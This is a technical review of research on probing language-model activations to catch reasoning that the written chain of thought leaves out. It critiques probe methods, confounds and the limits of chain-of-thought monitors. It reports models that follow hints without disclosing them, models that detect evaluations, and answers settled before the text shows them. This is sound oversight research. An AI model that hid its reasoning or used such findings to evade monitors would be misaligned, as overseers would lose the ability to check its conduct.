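A small text classifier used as a teaching example represents one property in a way that linear probes can't read. It detects eight properties of short texts, such as whether a text mentions food or a country, each with more than 95% accuracy. On one of its layers, which has 64 coordinates, linear probes have an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties, but 0.49 for the mention of a country, which is no better than guessing. A probe that contains a small neural network has an AUROC of 0.99 for that property, so the layer does contain the information.

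The layer stores whether a text mentions a country almost entirely along a single axis, which is also close to the direction for food. Zero on this axis separates texts that mention food from those that don't. Texts that mention a country lie close to zero on either side, while the rest lie further out. A linear probe's score can only rise or fall steadily along an axis, so it can't detect which texts lie in the middle, even though the property needs only one dimension. Squaring the position along the food direction detects country mentions with an AUROC of 0.976. The example proves that such coding is possible, but not that language models use it for hidden reasoning.

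Extra dimensions can make a property easier for a linear probe to read. For example, suppose the property is whether a point's two coordinates have the same sign. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have this property, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) don't. These points are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates the first pair from the second. But if each point also has a third coordinate equal to the product of the first two, a plane can separate them. A model that compresses its activations might drop this kind of extra coordinate.

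Compactness does help with training nonlinear probes. A probe that can use the squares and products of coordinates needs about 13 million extra weights in 5,120 dimensions but only 55 in ten. If hidden reasoning lies in a known 10-dimensional subspace, researchers could look for distance coding there with a few hundred examples.

### Flat and hyperbolic probes

The 2026 workshop paper *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* describes a case in a real language model where greater compactness came with lower readability. It compares flat probes with hyperbolic ones. The area of a circle grows with the square of its radius in flat space but exponentially in hyperbolic space, which leaves room for the many branches of a tree. Since proofs and arguments often branch, a hyperbolic probe might suit them better.

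*What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason* is the author's own account of the experiment, which used two models with the same architecture. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on a reasoning model's chains of thought, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had ordinary instruction training. The data were 1,000 logic problems that take one to five steps to solve. Each probe mapped activations into a five-dimensional space, flat or hyperbolic, so that the distance between two points would match the difference in reasoning depth.

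At the final layer, the hyperbolic probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.967 with the true distances in both models. The flat probe did almost as well on the ordinary model (0.955) but fell to 0.488 on the reasoning model, where it had scored about 0.97 up to layer 21. Over the last few layers, the participation ratio of the reasoning model's activations fell from 45.5 to 25.8, while the ordinary model's ended at 43.1. The flat probe therefore did much worse on the more compact representation.

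This is a single comparison between two 7-billion-parameter models, which differed in more than their participation ratio. The variance of the activations' lengths also roughly tripled in the reasoning model's last layers. The hyperbolic probe squeezes every point into a ball of fixed size, which may protect it from such changes even if the activations have no tree-like structure. The logic problems were also chains without branches, which fit into flat space just as well. Testing a flat probe with a similar squeezing step would help separate these explanations. In another test at the final layer, the hyperbolic probe's correlation was 0.871 when it read only words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", but 0.390 when it averaged over all the tokens.

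Tree-like structure near the output doesn't seem to be special to reasoning models either. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured it in ten open-weight models, using the distances between prompt tokens. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, they added the distances within the two pairs. They then took half the gap between the two largest of the three sums, which is zero on a tree, and divided it by the largest distance in the set. They found that final layers were more tree-like than middle layers, including in models without special training for reasoning. But the triangle inequality limits the ratio, as they define it, to at most 0.5, and they report middle-layer values close to 1. Their measurements must differ from the stated definition, so they are weak evidence.

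The experiment used both probes to recover how many steps a problem takes, which is not the same as detecting whether the model leaves reasoning out of its text. The results suggest that the choice of geometry can matter in the last layers of a reasoning model, and that probing only the final layer might miss information that is easy to read a few layers earlier.

### Counting directions by removing them

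Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed the train-and-remove procedure that could count the directions separating hidden from open reasoning. They called it iterative nullspace projection and used it to remove information such as gender from text representations. If w is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, each round replaces every activation x with

x′ = x − (w·x)w

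The new activations have no component along w, so the old probe gives them all the same score, and the next probe has to use another direction.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe, an older type of representation with one fixed vector per word. A linear classifier at first distinguished male-biased from female-biased words perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. They concluded that gender is spread over dozens to hundreds of directions. Removing ten directions found by their method reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left it at 80.7%.

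However, the number of rounds can greatly overstate the number of directions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, 2022) repeated the gender experiments and removed only the direction between the average male vector and the average female vector. This one projection had the same effect as 10 to 15 rounds of iterative nullspace projection. The original method fits each classifier to leave the widest possible gap on either side of its boundary. The boundary therefore depends mostly on the points nearest to it, and the classifier's direction can miss much of the difference between the averages.

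A shortage of data has a similar effect. The earlier example has a single shift of length 5 in 5,120 dimensions. If each round estimates the shift's direction from a fresh batch of 100 examples per class, the first estimate is mostly error, so removing it leaves a shift of length 4.5. After ten rounds, a shift of about 2.7 remains, and the eleventh probe still has an AUROC of about 0.69. Anyone counting rounds would report more than ten directions when there is only one.

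*LEACE* (2023) explains why a single projection can be enough. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The "if" direction holds because, for the usual convex measures of error, a linear probe's average error is at least as large as it would be if every activation were replaced by its class average. When those averages are all equal, the probe would then make the same prediction for every class, which is just a constant guess. This also explains the failure on texts that mention a country, since a class near zero and a class far out on both sides can have the same average.

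LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Then it removes the directions that correlate with the labels and reverses the rescaling. With two classes, there is only one difference between averages, so it removes at most one direction.

This guarantee, which researchers call linear guardedness, covers only linear probes. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy after the 35 rounds, although another nonlinear classifier did no better than chance. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit the method. And it applies to a probe's average error, not to how well the probe ranks cases. Suppose every positive case scores 0, while 90% of the negatives score −1 and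 the other 10% score 9. Both classes average 0, but a positive outranks a random negative 90% of the time.

The most important gap for hidden reasoning is that the guarantee applies to the data as a whole, not to each group within it. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE on representations of chest X-rays to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which was strongly associated with the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, probes could still detect who had one.

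An overall AUROC near 0.5 can conceal good detection within subgroups. Suppose a probe ranks hidden above open reasoning perfectly within maths and within history, but gives every maths response a higher score than any history response. If 30% of the hidden-reasoning responses and 70% of the open ones are about maths, the overall AUROC is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, which is close to chance, even though the AUROC within each subject is 1.

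The example with 25 contexts has the same problem. LEACE would remove the difference between the overall averages, which is a single direction. But within each context, a shift of length 4.9 would remain, and a probe trained on that context alone would still have an AUROC of 0.9997. Pooling all the data and removing directions is therefore the wrong way to measure consistency. It would be better to find the difference between hidden and open reasoning separately in each context and compare the differences.

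Comparing the estimated directions requires a lot of data. With 100 examples per class in 5,120 dimensions, two independent estimates of the same shift would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, because their errors are almost perpendicular. A researcher could easily mistake them for nearly unrelated directions. Testing each probe in the other contexts is more informative. A probe trained on one context would score about 0.94 in another if the shift were the same, and about 0.5 if the shifts were perpendicular.

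## How can one tell that a probe reads the reasoning itself?

The calculations above assume that the two classes differ only in whether the reasoning is hidden. In real training data, the classes usually differ in other ways too, and a probe learns whatever best separates them. If the hidden-reasoning examples are also longer, cover a different topic, or follow a different format, the probe can score well without detecting anything about the reasoning.

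Such a shortcut can go a long way. Suppose 80% of the hidden-reasoning responses are about maths, but only 20% of the open ones. A detector that knew only the subject would have an AUROC of 0.8. In general, as He and colleagues show, a detector of this kind has

AUROC = ½ + β/2

where β is the difference between the two shares (0.6 in this case). A probe that scores higher must have found something besides the subject. A probe that scores lower may have found something too, since it might make poor use of the subject. If all the hidden examples are about maths and none of the open ones are, β is 1 and the subject alone gives a perfect score.

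### A perfect probe on compact activations

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a case where β is 1. They asked whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation) differently. They labelled 250 logic questions from LogiQA 2.0 as deductive, 250 science questions from ARC-Challenge as inductive, and 250 questions from αNLI as abductive (each asks which of two hypotheses better explains two observations). The label therefore always coincided with the benchmark.

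The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and trained a linear probe on each layer. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. At that layer, the deductive, inductive and abductive groups hardly overlapped, and their intrinsic dimensions were 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6 in a 5,120-dimensional space. These estimates may be too low because they use only about 180 to 230 correctly answered questions per group. At first glance, the results are what one would expect if compact representations made reasoning easy to read.

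Sahoo and colleagues argue that the probe detected only format. They used ridge regression to predict the activations from each question's benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the predictions and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

But the benchmark is one of the removed features, and it corresponds exactly to the reasoning label. Suppose the model had a coordinate that was 1 for deductive reasoning and 0 otherwise. It would be 1 for every LogiQA question and 0 for all the others, so the regression could predict it from the benchmark, and subtracting the prediction would leave almost nothing. The probe's accuracy would fall to chance even though the model represented deduction perfectly.

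Accuracy would drop to chance whatever the model represents. Regressing out the benchmark leaves all three groups with practically the same average activation. By the theorem in *LEACE*, the best linear probe then makes the same guess for every question, which is right a third of the time when the three classes are the same size. The drop is therefore not evidence that the model lacks distinct representations of the three kinds of reasoning, nor is the original 100% accuracy evidence that it has them.

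Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may have removed genuine signal. They suggest removing only the option count and response length, but leave this to future work. I doubt this would show whether the probe reads the reasoning itself. The probe was still nearly perfect when they compared only LogiQA and ARC-Challenge, which both have four options. Those benchmarks differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in the reasoning they are supposed to require. Their other suggestion, to look for different kinds of reasoning within one benchmark, is better.

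One of their smaller results also looks wrong. They report that a classifier using only the number of options was 33.3% accurate. Only the 250 αNLI questions have two options, so the classifier can identify all of them. Guessing "deductive" for the other 500 gets half of those right, so the accuracy should be 66.7%.

### Why the steering test doesn't help

Sahoo and colleagues also tried steering the model by adding the difference between two groups' average activations while it answered questions it had previously got wrong. It got 40.0% right, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. Their p-value of 0.286 corresponds to five of the 20 random directions doing at least as well, since (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) is 0.286.

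However, they used at most 15 questions, so the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one question. With 20 random directions, the chosen direction would have had to beat them all to get a p-value below 0.05. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used 617 questions to test a direction for answer correctness in Qwen2-7B. That direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random one. On 15 questions, an effect of 9.1 points would be about one question, which is far too small to distinguish from luck.

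The third piece of evidence comes from the text of the responses. The researchers compared each response with short descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and the closest description matched the response's label 42.5% of the time. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. But the rate expected by chance is 33.3%, and with 750 responses, chance alone would almost never produce a rate as high as 42.5%. The text is therefore related to the label, though the vocabulary of each benchmark could account for this.

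The study is also less relevant to hidden reasoning than its title suggests. The researchers switched off the model's thinking mode and took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so their probes could only detect how it represented the question.

### Control tasks

A probe can also do well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could predict the tags only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

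A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes performed almost equally well on the real task, but the network's ability to memorise could explain nearly all of its accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this design because "love", for example, can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore simply to memorise each word's tag, which makes the control quite unlike the real task.

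Studies of language models often use a looser version of the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. If the test questions are new, no probe can predict random labels for them, so the control score will be near chance however flexible the probe is. This version can expose a leak between the training and test sets, but it can't detect a confound. Sahoo and colleagues' probe easily passed a similar test, in which they shuffled the labels 5,000 times (p < 0.0002), but it still couldn't distinguish a kind of reasoning from a benchmark.

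### Matching the text

Researchers can rule out a confound by matching the classes on it. Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, shows how easy it is to match the wrong thing. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The paper concludes that the probe had learned meaningful features rather than spurious correlations.

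Those baselines don't cover the format of a benchmark question. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from users' chat prompts of similar length. When another model rewrote the chat prompts as benchmark-style questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting the prompts in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the format. This shows that matching length is not enough, though it doesn't refute the earlier probe's results, since that probe had different training data.

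Devbunova next trained a probe on all four combinations of layout and context. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten chat prompts and none of the conversational evaluation prompts. She concludes that a probe can learn to detect the context once the layout no longer predicts the label.

The probe may instead have learned to recognise ShareGPT, a collection of user chats that supplied all of her deployment prompts and none of her evaluation prompts. The conversational evaluation prompts were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which give a model little reason to think it is being tested.

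*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from more closely matched prompts. The prompts in each of its 16 pairs had the same task, style, length and topic, and differed only in whether the wording suggested a test or ordinary use. This rules out most accidental differences, but the probe could still be responding to the wording rather than to a conclusion the model draws from it. Some studies of deception also remove the difference in wording by comparing identical denials from a lying model and an honest one.

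Researchers can also match examples after training. Jeong and colleagues tested their probes for reasoning operations on passages that contained vocabulary typical of a different operation. The AUROC for Qwen3-8B was still 0.919. When they compared only passages from similar positions in the response, the AUROC was at least 0.916. Their probes therefore used more than a few characteristic words or the position of a passage.

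### Testing on new data

A probe that has learned a quirk of one dataset should do worse on another. Jeong and colleagues' Qwen3-8B probes had AUROCs of 0.938 and 0.948 on two new sets of questions without retraining, so they probably didn't rely on a quirk of the original questions. But a confound can also transfer. For example, a probe that recognises multiple-choice layouts will work on any benchmark where the layout correlates with the label.

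Poor transfer is also ambiguous. The probe may have relied on a confound, or the model may represent the same property along different directions in different contexts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found partial transfer. They took activations from a model's chain of thought and inserted them, one at a time, into a second run in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. They trained linear probes to predict this label on 25 tasks.

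For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from the same task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same type (such as arithmetic or spatial reasoning) and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. These scores alone can't distinguish a direction that tasks partly share from a mixture of a general signal and some task-specific confounds.

Activations from the same chain of thought closely resemble each other. Even within one task, a probe could therefore score well by recognising the question if researchers split activations randomly between the training and test sets. To prevent this, Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all activations from each question in the same set.

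### Comparing the probe with a reader

If a classifier can detect the same thing from the text alone, there is no need to look inside the model. The simplest way to check this is to train the same kind of classifier as the probe on word counts instead of activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried several text classifiers for unsafe prompts, including ones based on words, word pairs, short character sequences and length alone, and used the best one as its baseline.

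Word counts are a weak baseline, though. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a probe for sentiment had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for word counts. The paper attributes the gap to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. Readers understand such phrases, so a probe can beat word counts without finding anything a reader would miss. That may be true of Jeong and colleagues' probes too.

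The baseline also needs to include everything the model has written. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene, and compared probes with a baseline of word counts from the prompt. The probes did only slightly better than the baseline before the model reasoned, but much better afterwards. The paper takes this to mean that information about the decision appears during reasoning. That is plausible, but the model had by then written out its reasoning, which the baseline didn't include, so the extra information could have been available in that text.

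A probe for hidden reasoning should be compared with a capable chain-of-thought monitor that reads the full text of the same responses. The monitor should also get labelled examples, because the probe was trained on them. If the probe does better, it is using information that this monitor couldn't get from the text, although a better monitor might.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe can pass all of these checks and still detect something that has no effect on the model's output. Hidden reasoning is, by definition, computation that affects the output, so such a detection would be a false positive. For example, a model might encode a hint without using it, and a probe could detect the encoded hint.

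Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested Gemma-2-9B on a bracket-matching task that requires tracking how many brackets are still open. A linear probe recovered this number with 82.0% accuracy, but the model got none of the answers right. They conclude that the model had the information and failed to use it. However, they took the labels from the written reasoning steps and the activations from the ends of those same steps, so the probe may have been reading a number that the text had just given.

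A more direct test is to remove the information from the model's representations and see whether its predictions change. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, an older language model, and found that how well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the model's predictions depended on it.

When two properties are correlated in the data, removing one from a model's representations can damage the other. He et al. prove that if a method removes all linear information about one such property from the data as a whole, it must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the first readable within groups. So if removing a direction for hidden reasoning changed a model's answers, the cause might be lost information about the topic. Removing a random direction as a control would show whether any removal does similar damage, but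 it wouldn't rule out the loss of topic information as the cause.

Steering adds a direction instead of removing it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a variable and steering with it is a stronger test than doing either alone. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the output, though the model may not rely on it in normal use. Failed steering is weaker evidence, because a probe's direction may steer badly even when the model uses the information. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the two uses for truthfulness and sentiment, and the best direction for probing was not the best for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between the class averages. A probe's weights point in a different direction because they also compensate for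 noise.

Mehrafarin and Konstas avoid part of this problem by building an intervention into their labels, since they call an activation recovering only if it led the model to the correct answer. They also computed a direction for each question from the averages of its recovering and failed activations. Turning the last activation of LLaMA's immediate-answer prompt to point along this direction raised accuracy from 46% to 85%. Accuracy stayed at 46% when they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, even though their probes worked across questions. This may be partly because they used the correct answers to decide which activations counted as recovering, so each direction could contain the answer to its own question.

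## Can probes catch reasoning that the chain of thought leaves out?

Probes can catch some of the reasoning that the chain of thought leaves out. In several studies that ran probes and chain-of-thought monitors on the same responses, the probes often did better. But probes do much worse on data unlike their training data, and they were unreliable when researchers had no labelled examples of the hidden reasoning to train them on.

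### Which answers a hint has changed

Mirtaheri and Belkin tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, common sense and algebra. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then once per option with a hint pointing to that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an XML tag, or an earlier answer that the researchers had written as if the model had given it. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option and "aligned" if it chose that option with or without the hint. To exclude responses that mentioned the hint, they dropped those containing the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", but they didn't apply this filter when the hint was an earlier answer.

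Probes that read the activation at the end of the chain of thought separated motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The advantage was clear for Qwen and Gemma but smaller for Llama. Probes that read the activation before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the full text. These earlier probes also identified motivated responses when the comparison included responses that resisted the hint, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82.

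The monitor was a small model given no labelled examples, while the researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of model, benchmark and hint type. They also did not compare the early probes with a classifier that reads only the prompt. Because some questions are harder than others, such a classifier might be able to predict when a model will follow the hint.

Whether the hinted option is correct could also explain part of the result. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right without a hint and is equally likely to follow any hint. The hinted option would then be wrong in 20% of aligned responses and 93% of motivated ones. A detector using only whether the hinted option was wrong would have an AUROC of about 0.87. GPT-5-nano could use this clue too, if it could answer the questions correctly. Comparing motivated and aligned responses with equal numbers of wrong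 hints would show how much the probes depend on this clue.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had pointed to. At the end of the reasoning, accuracy was above 86% for Qwen and Gemma, where guessing would give 20% or 25%. In one example with Qwen, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the hint is in the prompt, so recovering it is weaker evidence of hidden reasoning than predicting its effect. The probes also recovered the hinted option accurately when the model didn't follow the hint.

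### How a recursive feature machine finds a subspace

These probes are recursive feature machines, which learn which directions matter when comparing two activations. Training repeats four steps:

1. Compute the similarity of each pair of training activations, K(x, x′) = exp(−√[(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)]/L). The matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards the distance, and L determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. At first, all directions count equally.
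2. Fit a predictor f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + …, which scores a new activation by its similarity to the training examples. Ridge regression chooses the weights α.
3. At each training activation, calculate the gradient of f, which is the direction in which a small change would raise the score fastest.
4. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose and average the results. This average becomes the new M.

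Mirtaheri and Belkin ran ten rounds. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the label depends only on the first. The gradients will mostly point along the first axis, so the new M will give the second coordinate little weight. Two activations that differ only in their second coordinate then count as almost identical, which makes the next predictor easier to fit.

The method also works when a label depends on distance from zero, as the mention of a country did in the small text classifier. The score rises in opposite directions on the two sides of zero, so the gradients average to roughly zero. Multiplying each gradient by itself removes its sign, so M still identifies the axis.

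In most comparisons, the recursive feature machine did at least as well as a linear probe, and its advantage was clearest before the model started reasoning. After reasoning, linear probes did better for Llama. Mirtaheri and Belkin show these results as a scatter plot and give no average margin, so it is hard to tell how much of the signal a linear probe misses.

### Answers that appear in the activations first

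Even without a hint, a model's activations can reveal its final answer before its chain of thought does. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They tried to predict the final answer at many points in each chain of thought, using three methods. At each point, they trained a probe on the activations so far, cut off the reasoning to make the model answer immediately (forced answering), and asked Gemini-2.5-Flash whether the text so far had indicated an answer, with "N/A" as an option.

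They used attention probes, which can draw on many tokens at once. In its simplest form, such a probe takes a weighted average of the activations x₁, x₂, … and applies a linear probe to the result. The weight on token t is

aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / [exp(q·x₁) + exp(q·x₂) + …]

where q is a direction learned in training. Tokens whose activations lie far along q dominate the average, so the probe can find the informative tokens wherever they occur.

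On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU, the probes and forced answering often gave the model's final answer from the start of its reasoning, well before the monitor could. Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, reports in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the best attention probe averaged 88% accuracy across all positions. Linear probes on single tokens never exceeded 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

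Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so the text still lagged behind the probe on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, by about half as much as on MMLU-Redux. The measure ignores any constant lead, so a probe that was always 20 points more accurate than the monitor would score zero.

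A reader who knew the right answers could probably have predicted many of the easy ones too, if the model usually gets such questions right. The "N/A" option discouraged the monitor from guessing this way, so the gap measures how late the text discloses an answer rather than how late a reader could predict it. Forced answering also revealed the early answers, without a trained probe.

Still, much of the later text made little difference to the result. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, they saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. Goodfire also found that responses in which the probe was highly confident contained half as many turning points, such as "Wait" or "Aha", though individual turning points didn't reliably coincide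 with shifts in the probe's confidence. Goodfire says it doesn't use the word "performative" to suggest deception. Training rewards correct answers, so the text only needs to be useful to the model.

Experiments with hints show a similar contrast between easy and hard tasks. *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that every model tested followed simple hints without disclosing them. The rate at which they did so exceeded the no-hint baseline by 0.03 for GPT-OSS and by 0.38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Complex hints barely increased how often the models chose the hinted answer. If this holds more widely, probes may be needed mostly for steps a model can do without writing them down.

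### Following a probe through the reasoning

A probe can also score every token, which gives a curve instead of a single number. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used such curves from the prompt and chain of thought to predict whether the response would be harmful. They tested seven open-weight models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

Their probe passes each activation through a small neural network and keeps the highest value so far in each output coordinate. It does this at several of the model's layers and combines the results. The researchers then described each curve of the probe's output by features such as its final level, its trend and how often it crossed its average, and trained a second classifier on them.

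On a standard test of harmful responses, probes that kept the highest values had an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.720 for probes that read only the last token. Language models that read the chain of thought scored between 0.66 and 0.88. The last-token scores also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

The overall AUROC is a poor guide to how well the probes detect hidden reasoning, because it covers all responses, and in most of them the chain of thought matched the response. In 3% to 12% of responses, depending on the model and dataset, the chain of thought looked safe but the response was harmful. The probes caught only about 40% of these cases at a 5% false-positive rate, with or without the curve features. If 1,000 responses included 50 such cases and 900 harmless ones, a monitor with these rates would catch about 20 of the 50 and raise about 45 false alarms.

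The curves seemed to help most when an ordinary probe was weak. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the ordinary probe's AUROC was below 0.70, adding the curve features raised it by 0.217 on average. For one Gemma model, it rose from 0.307 to 0.802. The ordinary probe may still have found something useful in that case, since reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.693, but someone would need labels from the new data to know to reverse them.

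The researchers found the same pattern when they predicted wrong answers to maths problems. On one benchmark, the gain correlated at −0.93 with the ordinary probe's score. This is partly arithmetic, because the gain is the new score minus the ordinary probe's score. If the new scores are all similar, the gain will be largest where the ordinary probe scored lowest.

Predictions of maths errors were also nearly as good after 5% of the chain of thought as after all of it. Errors that can be predicted this early may have more to do with how hard the problem is for the model than with its later reasoning.

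### When there is no text to read

Probes should be most useful for latent chains of thought, which leave no written reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two (CODI and SIM-CoT) reasoned in continuous vectors. The hint was a user's remark suggesting the correct answer, so hint-driven responses were those the model got right only with the hint.

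Some of the original models barely used the hints, so the researchers fine-tuned all the models to use them. After fine-tuning, accuracy with the hint was at least 93%. The study therefore examines behavior that the researchers had strengthened.

An attention probe on the tokens of the final answer was the best monitor for most tasks and models. When the model wrote out its maths, text monitors could match the probe, because relying on the hint often left a visible contradiction. The answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of hint-driven responses and 4% of the others. Such mismatches were less common on common-sense questions, where the chosen option was missing from the written reasoning in 26% of hint-driven responses and 7% of the others. When Ferreira and colleagues created a mismatch by substituting reasoning from a different question, a text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to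 0.82.

They also tried to turn the latent vectors into text. For maths, they used a tool that maps each vector to likely words. It recovered many of the numbers in the calculation, and monitors that read its output did about as well as monitors that read written reasoning. But for common-sense questions, SIM-CoT's decoder produced the same empty phrase, beginning with "People", for every vector.

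The researchers then tested the probes on a new benchmark of the same type. These are the AUROCs, with the scores on the original benchmarks calculated from the reported changes:

| Model | Maths, original | Maths, new | Questions, original | Questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
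| SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The probes transferred well for maths. On common-sense questions, they lost much more accuracy for the two latent models than for the others. On the new questions, checking whether SIM-CoT's answer matched the hint gave an AUROC of 0.63, higher than the probe's. Training SIM-CoT with a decoder didn't make its use of hints easier to detect.

A good score doesn't prove that the probe found the hint's influence. The hint was always correct, so the probe could succeed by detecting whether the model would have got the question wrong without the hint, which depends partly on how difficult the question is.

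### Nine tasks that defeat a reader

In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues collected nine tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 does poorly when it reads the chain of thought. For each task, they measured performance on data like the training data and on data about different subjects. They compared three kinds of probe with GPT-5.2 and with a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

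Their main score multiplies the share of positives a method catches by the share of negatives it clears. Getting 90% of each right gives 0.81. Random guessing gives at most 0.25, and flagging everything gives 0.

The probes did best at predicting whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. To get reliable labels, Ivanova and colleagues generated 50 continuations from each point and kept only points where at least 45 agreed. They also balanced the classes by length, because longer chains of thought are more likely to be near their end. After training on subjects other than maths, all three probes had AUROCs above 0.90 on maths puzzles. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance and predicted an imminent stop in more than 90% of cases. The test set had only 58 examples, but the gap between the probes and GPT-5.2 is large.

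However, the word-frequency classifier also did far better than GPT-5.2 on this task, so the chain of thought contained some of the information and GPT-5.2 failed to use it.

The task closest to hidden reasoning is to detect whether a model agreed with a user because of the user's stated opinion. The researchers collected anecdotes about moral dilemmas and generated 50 responses to each with the opinion and 50 without. They labelled responses by how often the opinion changed the model's verdict. On new anecdotes, a linear probe scored 0.809, and GPT-5.2, given a few labelled examples, scored 0.825. When the task changed to judging whether comments were sarcastic, both fell to about chance. The AUROCs fell less, so part of the drop came from thresholds that didn't suit the new data.

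The training set for this task contained 6,456 responses but only 181 anecdotes, so the data was far less varied than the number of responses suggests. The model's uncertainty between the options also offered a shortcut. The researchers measured this uncertainty by making the model answer immediately at several points in its reasoning, and it alone had an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm task. An undecided model is presumably easier to sway, and the same uncertainty may have helped the probes in the studies of hints.

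The probes did badly at predicting whether a chain of thought would make a model report more or less confidence in its decision than usual. No method exceeded 0.48 even on familiar data, and all were near chance when the subject changed from ethics to maths. The training set had only 286 examples, and the task requires predicting two things in turn, because the model is given its earlier response but not its earlier reasoning when it rates its confidence.

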